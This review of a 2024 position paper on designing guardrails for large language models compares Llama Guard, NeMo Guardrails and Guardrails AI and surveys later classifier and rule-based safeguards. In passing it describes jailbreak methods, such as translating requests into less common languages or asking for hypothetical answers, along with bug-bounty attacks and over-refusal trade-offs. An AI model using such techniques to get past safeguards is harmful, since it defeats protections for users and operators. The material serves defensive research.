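# "Building Guardrails for Large Language Models": the 2024 position paper by Dong and co-authors

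## The paper and the three guardrail tools it reviews

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce text that their operators do not want, such as abuse, instructions for a crime, somebody's private details, or invented facts. A guardrail is a program that inspects what goes into or comes out of such a model and blocks or changes it where necessary. In 2024, nine researchers, most of them at the University of Liverpool, published *Position: Building Guardrails for Large Language Models Requires Systematic Design* (Dong, Mu and colleagues). The paper argues that guardrails should go through the full engineering process that makers of cars and aircraft already follow for safety-critical software, from written specification to testing and release. It starts by reviewing three open-source tools, Meta's Llama Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and Guardrails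 AI, from a San Francisco company of the same name.

Dong and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, typically a model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce their risks. In their example, a request relates to child exploitation, and the guardrail may stop it before it reaches the model or alter the answer until it is harmless. The definition allows any technique, including a list of forbidden words or a second language model that checks all of the first one's output.

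Training a model to be safe changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people rate the model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust the weights. A guardrail does not change the weights. It treats the finished model as a black box, so it can be used by the many companies that rent models they can neither open nor retrain. In *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that introduced NVIDIA's tool, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) drew the same contrast between "embedded" rails, which training fixes inside the model, and "programmable" rails, which a developer adds at run time. They advised using both. Dong and colleagues leave accuracy to the model, but they concede that model and guardrail may share responsibility for robustness, the ability to hold up under unusual or hostile inputs.

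### Publication and the position track

The first version appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 2 February 2024 under the shorter title *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, and the authors revised it on 29 May. The final version came out in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, held in Vienna. Yi Dong and Ronghui Mu contributed equally as first authors, and Xiaowei Huang is the corresponding author. Six of the nine authors worked in Liverpool's computer science department. The others were at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, WMG at the University of Warwick, and Loughborough University's London campus.

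ICML had just created a track for position papers. The track had 75 papers in 2024, compared with more than 2,600 in the main track, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet*. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, the track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), told authors that reviewers would look mainly for a compelling perspective that deserved wider exposure among machine-learning researchers. A follow-up in January 2024 listed six criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, quality of communication, and context in the literature. Reviewers did not have to agree with the position.

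When the paper was accepted, ICML did not require position papers to address opposing views. For 2026, it requires every position paper to include an "Alternative Views" section in the body that addresses at least one credible opposing view, and reviewers assess how well it does so. Dong and colleagues included no such section, so readers have to look elsewhere for the case against their proposals. Acceptance shows that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but it doesn't show that they checked the description of each tool.

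### How the three tools work

Dong and colleagues reviewed three open-source tools that they had managed to run themselves. They left out the guardrails that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google already offered because those products were closed or too poorly documented to reproduce.

Llama Guard is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Meta's researchers built it by taking the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, and training it further on examples, which makes it a learned classifier. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the tool takes the protected model's input and output, along with user-specified categories, and predicts which category the text falls into.

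In *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), each query to the classifier contains the guidelines for every category, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the required answer format. The classifier then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds a line with codes for the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is labelled safe, but the reply is labelled unsafe under criminal planning. A developer can change the categories by rewriting the prompt. To make this work, the team sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training example and relabelled the example as safe, so that the model would learn to apply only the categories in its prompt.

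Dong and colleagues object that Llama Guard's output is not guaranteed, because it depends on how well the model interprets the categories and how accurately it predicts. Meta's own figures lend this some support. Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier catches more unsafe text with fewer false alarms. A perfect score is 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of real conversations with its own definition of toxicity. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the measure also depends on how common unsafe examples are in each set. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard still did better than the two moderation services in the same test, OpenAI's (0.588) and Perspective API (0.532).

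NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for steering a conversation. Developers write its rules in Colang, a small programming language that mixes English with Python. The rules describe flows, which specify what the bot does in response to the user. The rules refer to messages by "canonical forms", short descriptions of their meaning, such as "ask about capabilities".

Before a flow can run, the system must match the user's new message to a canonical form. According to Dong and colleagues, it uses a small ready-made model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to convert the message into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. It retrieves the developer's canonical forms whose stored vectors are closest, a technique known as K-nearest-neighbour search. The system then calls the language model three times. The first call turns the message into an intent, with the retrieved examples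 as a guide and the model's randomness set to zero. The second produces the bot's next step, using the most similar stored flows as an example. The third writes the reply, given the five most relevant bot intents and any relevant chunks of data.

Rebedea and colleagues explain that the second stage depends on whether the canonical form matches a flow the developer has written. If it does, the Colang interpreter reads the next step from that flow. Otherwise, the language model generates the next step. A developer who wants the bot to stay out of politics can write a flow whose next step is to decline, so that the last call only words the refusal. The process costs about three times as much as an unguarded call and takes about three times as long, because each call has to wait for the one before.

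Guardrails AI mainly checks a language model's output. The developer writes a specification in RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), a dialect of the tag-based format XML. According to Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL*, the specification sets the structure of the answer, the type of each field, the quality criteria, and the action to take when a criterion fails. The developer then loads the specification into a "guard" and wraps the guard around the call to the model, so that the guard checks every answer before the application receives it.

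When a check fails under the "reask" setting, the library sends the model a corrective prompt that names the failed criterion, then checks the new answer. Other settings repair the answer in code, drop the offending field, return nothing, or only log the failure. For example, if a field must have two words, the automatic repair keeps only the first two. Dong and colleagues note that a developer can also attach classifier models to judge qualities such as toxicity, which formatting rules cannot capture. Guardrails AI warns that if a specification contains a criterion the library does not support, the library by default raises no error and performs no quality checks on that field unless the developer has turned on strict mode.

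### The "Type 1" and "Type 2" labels

Dong and colleagues class all three tools as neural-symbolic systems, which combine a trained neural network with explicit rules or logic. The labels come from a six-type scale that the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a February 2020 lecture and that Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues explained in *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2020). Type 1 is ordinary deep learning whose inputs and outputs are symbols, as in translation. Lamb and colleagues grant that some would find it a stretch to call this neural-symbolic. Type 2 loosely couples a neural network with a symbolic problem solver. Lamb and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which pairs a network with a search through possible moves.

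Llama Guard fits Type 1 easily because it uses only a neural network to turn input text into a text verdict. Guardrails AI is Type 2 because its core is a symbolic program that calls classifiers.

NeMo is harder to classify. Dong and colleagues assign it to Type 1 and note that its effectiveness depends closely on the nearest-neighbour match. That match uses a learned component, but an interpreter then executes Colang flows, which are explicit rules. By Lamb and colleagues' definitions, NeMo looks more like Type 2, or perhaps Type 3, where a network and a symbolic system handle complementary tasks and pass results to each other. The label matters somewhat to the wider argument, because Dong and colleagues recommend more deeply coupled designs partly on the ground that existing tools use only the simplest kind.

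### Checking the comparison table

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues compare the tools on five properties. "Monitoring rules" means that users can customise what the guardrail checks, and "enforcement rules" means that it can force a predefined response once it detects something. "Multi-modal support" means that it can handle material other than text, such as images or audio. "Output check" means that it validates the model's answer, and "scalability support" refers to the range of language models it works with. They leave scalability support blank for Llama Guard, which never interacts directly with the model it protects.

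| Property | Llama Guard | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-modal support | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scalability support | – | No | Yes |

Most of these entries are accurate. For example, Llama Guard only returns a verdict and leaves the application to act on it. But three entries conflict with what the tools' makers had already published in 2023.

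The first doubtful entry is the "yes" for Llama Guard under multi-modal support. Inan and colleagues describe a classifier built on a text model for written prompts and replies, and they mention no image or audio input. Image support came with a later version built on Llama 3.2, which Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* presents as a tool for prompts that combine text and images. The "yes" for NeMo in the same row is also doubtful. Colang can treat a click or a gesture as an event, but the safety checks in the 2023 paper all work on text.

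NeMo also had an output check. Rebedea and colleagues describe an output moderation rail in which a language model checks whether the draft reply is legal, ethical and harmless, and the user receives the reply only if it passes. In their test with gpt-3.5-turbo, input and output moderation together blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% without the rails, and wrongly blocked 2% of helpful ones. Dong and colleagues justify their "no" by observing that NeMo does not further validate text that a Colang flow brings in from GPT. That is true of a flow without an output rail, so "optional" would have been the accurate entry. Their own main text mentions NeMo's ready-made checks for hallucinations, or invented facts, in responses.

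The appendix's claim that NeMo works only with ChatGPT is wrong. Rebedea and colleagues tested its dialogue rules on 231 banking queries and reported good results with two smaller open models, falcon-7b-instruct and llama2-13b-chat. They also supplied sample applications for other models, including Vicuna and Dolly. The appendix again contradicts the body of the paper, where Dong and colleagues write that NeMo serves models "including but not limited to GPT". They give no reason for the appendix entry, but perhaps they had run NeMo only with ChatGPT.

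A reader choosing a tool from this table would have underrated NeMo on two counts and might have trusted Llama Guard with images, which it could not read. Dong and colleagues' broader conclusion holds up better. They say the tools supply basic infrastructure (a rule language and an example workflow) without a study of how to turn it into a satisfactory guardrail. Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA had already made a similar point, warning that their sample applications were not ready-made safety features and advising against relying on the toolkit alone for safety. The table also compares products that do different jobs. NVIDIA's *Research on Guardrails* lists Llama Guard among the moderation methods that NeMo supports, so a developer can run Llama Guard inside NeMo.

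### The tools in 2026

Llama Guard has reached version 4. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a 12-billion-parameter model that assesses text and images together, though Meta did not design it to assess images alone. The multi-modal entry for Llama Guard, which was wrong in 2024, would now be correct.

NVIDIA still develops NeMo Guardrails, and Colang has become less central to it. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24 has an engine called IORails that can run input and output checks on its own, including every built-in check that does not need Colang's context variables. Etikala's (2026) guide for Red Hat's developers, *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, shows how to put the toolkit in front of an AI agent without changing the agent's code.

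Harvey, a legal-technology company, bought Guardrails AI in a deal that Harvey's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), announced on 10 September. The founders and their team are moving to Harvey. Harvey (2026) reports more than 250,000 downloads of the framework a month. The framework's future as an open-source project is less clear because, according to a company profile by AI Engineer, Guardrails AI set 25 August 2026 as the cutoff for installation through Guardrails Hub, its channel for distributing ready-made checks.

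## The case for systematic design

Dong and colleagues base their argument on the requirements that a guardrail must enforce in a given application. They discuss four kinds: avoiding unintended responses such as hate speech, treating people fairly, respecting privacy and copyright, and preventing hallucination. Each is hard to meet on its own, and a real application usually needs several at once. These can conflict, so that enforcing one more strictly makes the system worse at another. Dong and colleagues say existing tools apply each rule independently and have no clear way to settle such conflicts. They therefore call for a full engineering process instead of filters added one at a time.

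The argument is most persuasive about choices that developers make without noticing. A toxicity filter typically scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. The threshold determines how many harmless messages the filter blocks for each harmful one it stops, so developers who keep the default are still choosing a trade-off. Dong and colleagues object that such thresholds lack valid justification. A written process would at least require someone to state and defend the trade-off.

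### Proposals for the four requirements

To address unintended responses, Dong and colleagues want agreed metrics for toxicity and similar faults, and they would score a guardrail by a certified bound, a proven limit on its failures. They argue that defences that stop known attacks often fail against stronger ones, so the cycle of new attacks and new defences could continue forever. A proof would end that cycle for every attack "within a permissible perturbation limit".

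One of the methods Dong and colleagues cite is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023). It deletes pieces of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter recognises a harmful prompt on its own, the method must also flag that prompt with any adversarial text added, up to a set length, because one of the shortened versions is the original. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified accuracy on a benchmark of harmful prompts was 92%. The guarantee doesn't apply to a jailbreak that rewords the request entirely, because deleting text can't recover the original. Dong and colleagues give examples of this kind. They cite researchers who got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating English requests into less widely used languages, and in their appendix ChatGPT explains how to hotwire a car once the user asks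 for a hypothetical response.

To improve fairness, Dong and co-authors propose cleaning and diversifying the training data, adjusting the model's parameters, and using tools that flag possibly biased answers for human review, with regular updates as social norms change. They expect the eventual measure of fairness to compare distributions of answers, but they don't discuss the problem this creates for guardrails. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect that a model's reference letters for women are less warm on average than its letters for men, because each letter may look fine on its own.

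On privacy and copyright, Dong and colleagues suggest that people put a personal watermark in documents they consider private or protected, and that developers agree not to train on marked text. Developers would also let users check whether a marked text is in the training data and would remove it from the model on request, which is called unlearning. The watermarking method they describe marks text as a language model generates it, by making the model more likely to use words from a secret "green" list. They do not explain how to watermark text that has already been written.

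For hallucination, Dong and co-authors recommend measuring uncertainty about meaning. A model's probabilities mostly reflect its confidence in particular words, so two phrasings of the same fact can look like disagreement. Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. They also mention conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers with a stated chance of including the right one. Either could work as a check on output, though a model that repeats the same false answer every time will look certain.

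Only the model's developer can do much of this work. A company that rents a closed model cannot clean the training data, change parameters, exclude watermarked text or apply unlearning. This weakens the paper's case somewhat, because such companies need guardrails most. The remaining methods, which a guardrail can use, are mainly the certified filter, the bias detector and the uncertainty check.

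### Evidence that requirements conflict

Dong and colleagues list several pairs of requirements that conflict, including fairness with both privacy and robustness. They also point out that general rules can clash with the needs of a specialist field. For example, a filter that treats "guns" and "crime" as warning signs would be useless to people who work in crime prevention.

Dong and co-authors' main example is the tension between safety and what they call intelligence. They cite a comparison of ChatGPT's March and June 2023 versions, in which the average reply to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. They ask whether guardrails are making the model's answers shallower.

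The figures cannot isolate guardrails as the cause. They describe GPT-4's replies to 100 questions that a model was not supposed to answer directly, and the March version already declined about four in five. It explained its refusals in a paragraph, while the June version gave a one-line apology, so part of the drop in length comes from shorter refusals. GPT-4's replies also shrank from an average of 638 characters to about 4 on a test of whether numbers are prime, which a filter for sensitive content would not explain. GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered slightly more of the sensitive questions in June. The researchers who ran the comparison thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but they could not see inside the system.

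Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, offered another explanation. A chatbot gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning shapes its behaviour. Fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it, and developers use it partly to prevent undesirable outputs. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence its capabilities had declined. Dong and colleagues report this explanation fairly but still attribute the terser style to guardrails, although fine-tuning is a form of training, not a guardrail. They also credit Narayanan and Kapoor with a finding about creativity that the essay does not contain.

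*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) gives better evidence of the conflict. It compares commercial products, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and OpenAI's, and finds that stronger security often reduces usability.

Rules can also interact in ways unrelated to the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy and a conversation, and asked for the exact set of rules the conversation broke. Each rule stood alone in the easier version, while in the harder one exceptions could waive some rules and certain conditions made others stricter. GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.0% on the easier version to 35.3% on the harder one, and the score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which OpenAI built to apply custom policies, fell from 38.6% to 2.0%.

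The harder policies were also longer, with about 29 rules compared with 16, so length may explain some of the drop. But when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 42.3% on the harder version. The model could apply many of the rules but mostly failed at working out how they combined. This supports Dong and colleagues' worry about independent rules better than the ChatGPT example does.

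### From requirements to a design

Dong and colleagues' first general proposal is to resolve conflicts within a specific context. They doubt that any general framework could resolve every conflict, and they want guardrails built for "specific, well-defined scenarios", deciding in each which requirements are critical and which can be relaxed. They suggest drawing on requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system must do, and on earlier work in that field that combined logic with decision theory.

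Dong and colleagues would give the decision to a multidisciplinary group of experts. The idea draws on socio-technical theory, which treats people, institutions and technology as interdependent parts of one system. It also draws on the whole-system approach used in healthcare, in which local stakeholders meet and keep revising a shared solution. For a hospital chatbot, the group might include clinicians, patients, lawyers and engineers. It would decide, for example, whether the bot may discuss overdoses, and record its reasons. Dong and colleagues do not explain how the group should reach a decision or who has the final say when members disagree. These are the hard parts, because people who fully understand a conflict may still want different outcomes.

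The group also needs to write requirements that somebody can test. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a model can produce any text at all, a perfect guardrail exists only for policies that an algorithm can decide. An algorithm can check for banned phrases, but it cannot decide in general whether a program would do harm when run. They therefore advise against requirements of the form "never output X" where X depends on meaning or effect. A better requirement states a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and adversary. Whoever sets the policy has to choose between blocking too much and letting too much through, and Amer and colleagues think this choice should be made openly.

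Dong and colleagues' third proposal is that, within the guardrail, learned components handle common cases, where there is plenty of data, and symbolic components handle rare ones, where explicit rules are easier to inspect. This division makes sense for rare cases that somebody has foreseen, such as an unusual legal exemption. It is less clearly right for a new kind of jailbreak, because nobody can write a rule for an attack they haven't foreseen.

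Because resolving conflicts is complicated, Dong and co-authors suggest that a guardrail might need a closer union of its neural and symbolic parts, up to "Type 6" on Kautz's scale, where a neural network does true symbolic reasoning. Their example is the pointer network, which answers by selecting items from its input in order. Given a list of cities, for instance, it returns a route. This is the most speculative of their proposals. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) wrote in *Neurosymbolic AI* that no fully fledged Type 6 system for combinatorial reasoning existed yet. Lamb and colleagues, whom the paper cites here, regard Type 6 as important for theory, but suggest that the looser hybrids of Types 3 to 5 may resolve the practical tension between effective learning and sound reasoning.

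### The V-model and the levels of verification

The fourth proposal is to run the whole project as a rigorous development process, and Dong and colleagues suggest the V-model. One arm of the V goes down from requirements through system design to individual components. The other goes back up through matching tests. Component tests check the components, integration tests check the design, and acceptance tests check the requirements. If a hospital requires that its chatbot never reveal one patient's records to another, the team would write the acceptance test for this before building a filter. Dong and colleagues compare guardrails with car and aircraft software, citing the industry standards ISO 26262 and DO-178.

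The comparison works best for narrow applications. Engineers can list most of what a braking system will encounter, but a general chatbot has to accept any text users type. A bank's customer-service assistant is somewhere in between, and the V-model would probably be worthwhile for systems like it.

Dong and colleagues want to certify each requirement statistically, by testing samples to show at a stated confidence level that the failure rate is below a set limit. Where requirements conflict, they would also use a Pareto front, the set of options for which no objective can be improved without worsening another. They would then use the evidence to make a safety argument, in a form stakeholders can follow, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

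Dong and co-authors also warn that verification methods differ in strength, and they use a scale from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

| Level | What the verification provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random for wider coverage |
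| 4 | An automated search for failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | The same search, guided also by the system's internal states |
| 6 | A method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same eventual coverage, combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | As Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
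| 10 | As Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dong and colleagues place commonly used attacks at Level 1, some systematic testing methods at Level 5 or 6, and the sampling methods they favour between Levels 7 and 9. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, so some of the sampling methods may fall short.

Reaching the top of the scale also requires a formal specification and a model of the world in which the system operates. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot. Whether its advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who receives it. People also disagree about borderline cases, and a proof at Level 10 would be only as good as the definition of harm it used.

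### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how certification and a Pareto front would work together. A team tests four settings of a guardrail on the same 1,000 harmful prompts and also measures how often each setting refuses acceptable requests.

| Setting | Harmful prompts missed | Upper bound on miss rate (95% confidence) | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.05% | 12% |
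| B | 10 | 1.7% | 6% |
| C | 20 | 2.9% | 7% |
| D | 40 | 5.2% | 2% |

B misses fewer harmful prompts and refuses fewer acceptable requests than C, so the team can discard C. The other three form the Pareto front, because any option that beats one of them in one column does worse in the other.

The upper bound allows for chance variation in the sample. If A's true miss rate were 1.05%, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce five or fewer misses only about 5% of the time. If the team requires a miss rate below 2% with 95% confidence, A and B pass and D fails.

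Testing four settings makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance, which Dong and colleagues do not mention. A simple correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among the settings. This raises A's bound to about 1.3% and B's to just under 2%, so B still barely passes. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues had already published a more efficient method in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022). They split the data in two, use the first part to find the Pareto front and rank its settings by how likely they are to pass, then test them in that order on the second part and stop at the first failure. They used this method to make language models run faster without losing too much accuracy, but it would also suit a guardrail. Dong and colleagues call for combining Pareto fronts with statistical guarantees, which Pareto Testing had done two years before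 their paper came out.

Statistics alone cannot determine whether A or B is the better choice. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. In a million requests, A would stop about five more harmful ones than B and refuse about 60,000 more acceptable ones. Those extra refusals might be reasonable if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but far too many if they concern swearing in a homework helper. The multidisciplinary group would have to make and justify this value judgement.

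The bounds hold only for prompts like those in the sample. If the team collected its prompts from last year's jailbreaks, an attacker with a new technique could succeed far more often. Even if each attempt against B had only a 1% chance of success, somebody who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Amer and colleagues show that if a share α of uses comes from adversaries, each of whom succeeds with probability σ and then causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the guardrail's average error. A guardrail certified on ordinary traffic therefore also needs a separate test against people who are trying to break the system.

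Dong and colleagues include no example of this kind, invented or real. They don't build or test a guardrail using their own method, and their appendices only compare existing tools and reproduce ChatGPT's answers. Their paper makes a good case that requirements conflict and that somebody should decide openly how to settle the conflicts. But it gives no evidence that the full process produces a better guardrail than a competent team would by adding filters one by one, and it doesn't estimate how much extra work the process takes.

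## Whether guardrails need symbolic rules and can be given guarantees

In 2024, Dong and colleagues expected good guardrails to combine a trained network with explicit rules, and they hoped that developers could back a guardrail with a guarantee. The evidence since then is mixed on both points. Learned classifiers have done better on free text than their expectation implied, while rules have done best at controlling the actions of AI agents.

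### The case for learned classifiers

The strongest evidence that a learned classifier can be enough comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model trained to be helpful, but not harmless, wrote requests and answers for each category. The team added translations and paraphrases of these examples, along with automatically generated jailbreak attempts, and trained two classifiers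 on the results. One checks the user's request, while the other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

The constitution is close to the written requirement that Dong and colleagues call for. But it only shapes the training data, and no symbolic component applies its rules once the system is running.

Sharma and colleagues' best-known figures come from two systems. The first was a prototype, which 405 invited people could attack for rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The second system, built for deployment, was tested with automated jailbreak attempts and refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone.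 It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the approach work with much less compute. Their final system screens all traffic with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges the request and the answer together. The table compares this system with three earlier designs.

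| System | Computing cost relative to older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

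The final system clearly uses less compute than the older design, but it is less certain that it protects better. If it were no safer, 198,000 independent attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the new architecture.

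None of these systems is unbreakable, but safeguards can make an attack take much more effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though with substantial effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

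A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for particular users. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so biologists could still be refused often when the rate across all traffic is 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

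Anthropic's least compute-intensive design is also unavailable to many companies that need guardrails. It uses a probe that reads the model's internal numbers, which a company renting a closed model cannot access.

### Adding logic to the classifiers

Kang and Li (2024), in *R2-Guard*, make the case for combining learning with logic. They object that ordinary classifiers treat categories such as "self-harm" and "instructions for self-harm" as unrelated, although the second implies the first. R2-Guard works in three steps:

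1. Existing classifiers, including Llama Guard, score the text on each category and on whether it is unsafe overall.
2. The developer writes rules that connect the categories, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Each rule has a weight that determines how strongly it counts.
3. The system considers every combination of true and false for the categories. It multiplies the likelihood of each combination, according to the classifiers, by a bonus for the rules it satisfies. The probability that the text is unsafe is the share of the total score held by the combinations in which "unsafe" is true.

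Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifiers give self-harm a probability of 0.8 but "unsafe" only 0.4, and that the only rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", has a weight of 2. The rule multiplies the likelihood of any combination that satisfies it by e², or about 7.39.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Likelihood from classifiers | Satisfies the rule? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
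| True | False | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two "unsafe" rows add up to 2.95 out of 4.32, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.68. The rule has corrected an overall verdict that did not fit the classifier's own evidence. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the calculation soon becomes slow as variables are added. Kang and Li therefore also built a version that groups related categories and processes one group at a time. It took 6% as long, with similar accuracy.

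Across six benchmarks, R2-Guard's average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.869, compared with 0.772 for Llama Guard alone. Without the rules, taking the highest score from the same classifiers gave an average of 0.816, so the rules themselves added a modest 0.053.

R2-Guard's advantage looks larger under attack, where it flagged 98.7% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 74.7% for the classifiers without rules and 61.9% for Llama Guard. But every prompt in that test was unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from better telling unsafe prompts from safe ones and how much from flagging more prompts of every kind. R2-Guard also needs people to write its rules by hand, a limitation Kang and Li acknowledge.

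*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Its system prompts a language model to judge whether each of 16 statements is true of a request and its draft answer, such as whether the answer gives harmful steps. It turns the replies into probabilities and feeds them to a program in ProbLog, a logic language that handles uncertainty. If a rule for harmful answers or for needless refusals reaches a probability above 0.5, the model rewrites its draft accordingly. The paper compared PL-Guard with three alternatives on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous.

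| Method | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Second language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Policy pasted into the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but also refused 23 more harmless requests. None of the four methods beats another on both measures. The researchers tried PL-Guard with four versions of its policy but tested the judge in only one setting, so a stricter judge might have matched PL-Guard without using logic. The test also used answers from only one language model, and another language model scored them.

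PL-Guard's clearest advantage is that developers can trace its mistakes. In one case, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The language model estimated only a 6% chance that the request was harmful, and PL-Guard, applying its rules correctly to this wrong estimate, classified the draft answer as acceptable. Logic can't compensate for a misread request, but Chatterji and colleagues could see from the rules that the policy needed new statements about other people's records and the user's authority to see them. They also thought the benchmark's "unsafe" label was debatable, because the answer only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

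Rules may help more when a policy contains exceptions and conditions, which most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested could not handle. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) convert a written policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions and Python code combines the answers. A stronger model repeatedly generates cases where the program might depart from the policy, and the system revises the program to handle them. On four policy tasks, SCOPE had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, and its verdicts changed less between runs than those of leading reasoning models. Mazza and Levi say they gave up formal guarantees so that the method could handle policies that no logical solver accepts.

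R2-Guard, PL-Guard and SCOPE keep the network and the rules in separate parts that pass results to each other. None uses the deeply merged "Type 6" design that Dong and colleagues thought guardrails might need.

### Rules for agents that use tools

The best evidence for symbolic rules concerns agents, language models that act by calling software tools. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. They found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". In total, 85% had no verifiable requirement. This supports Dong and colleagues' complaint that developers build safeguards without first specifying what they must do.

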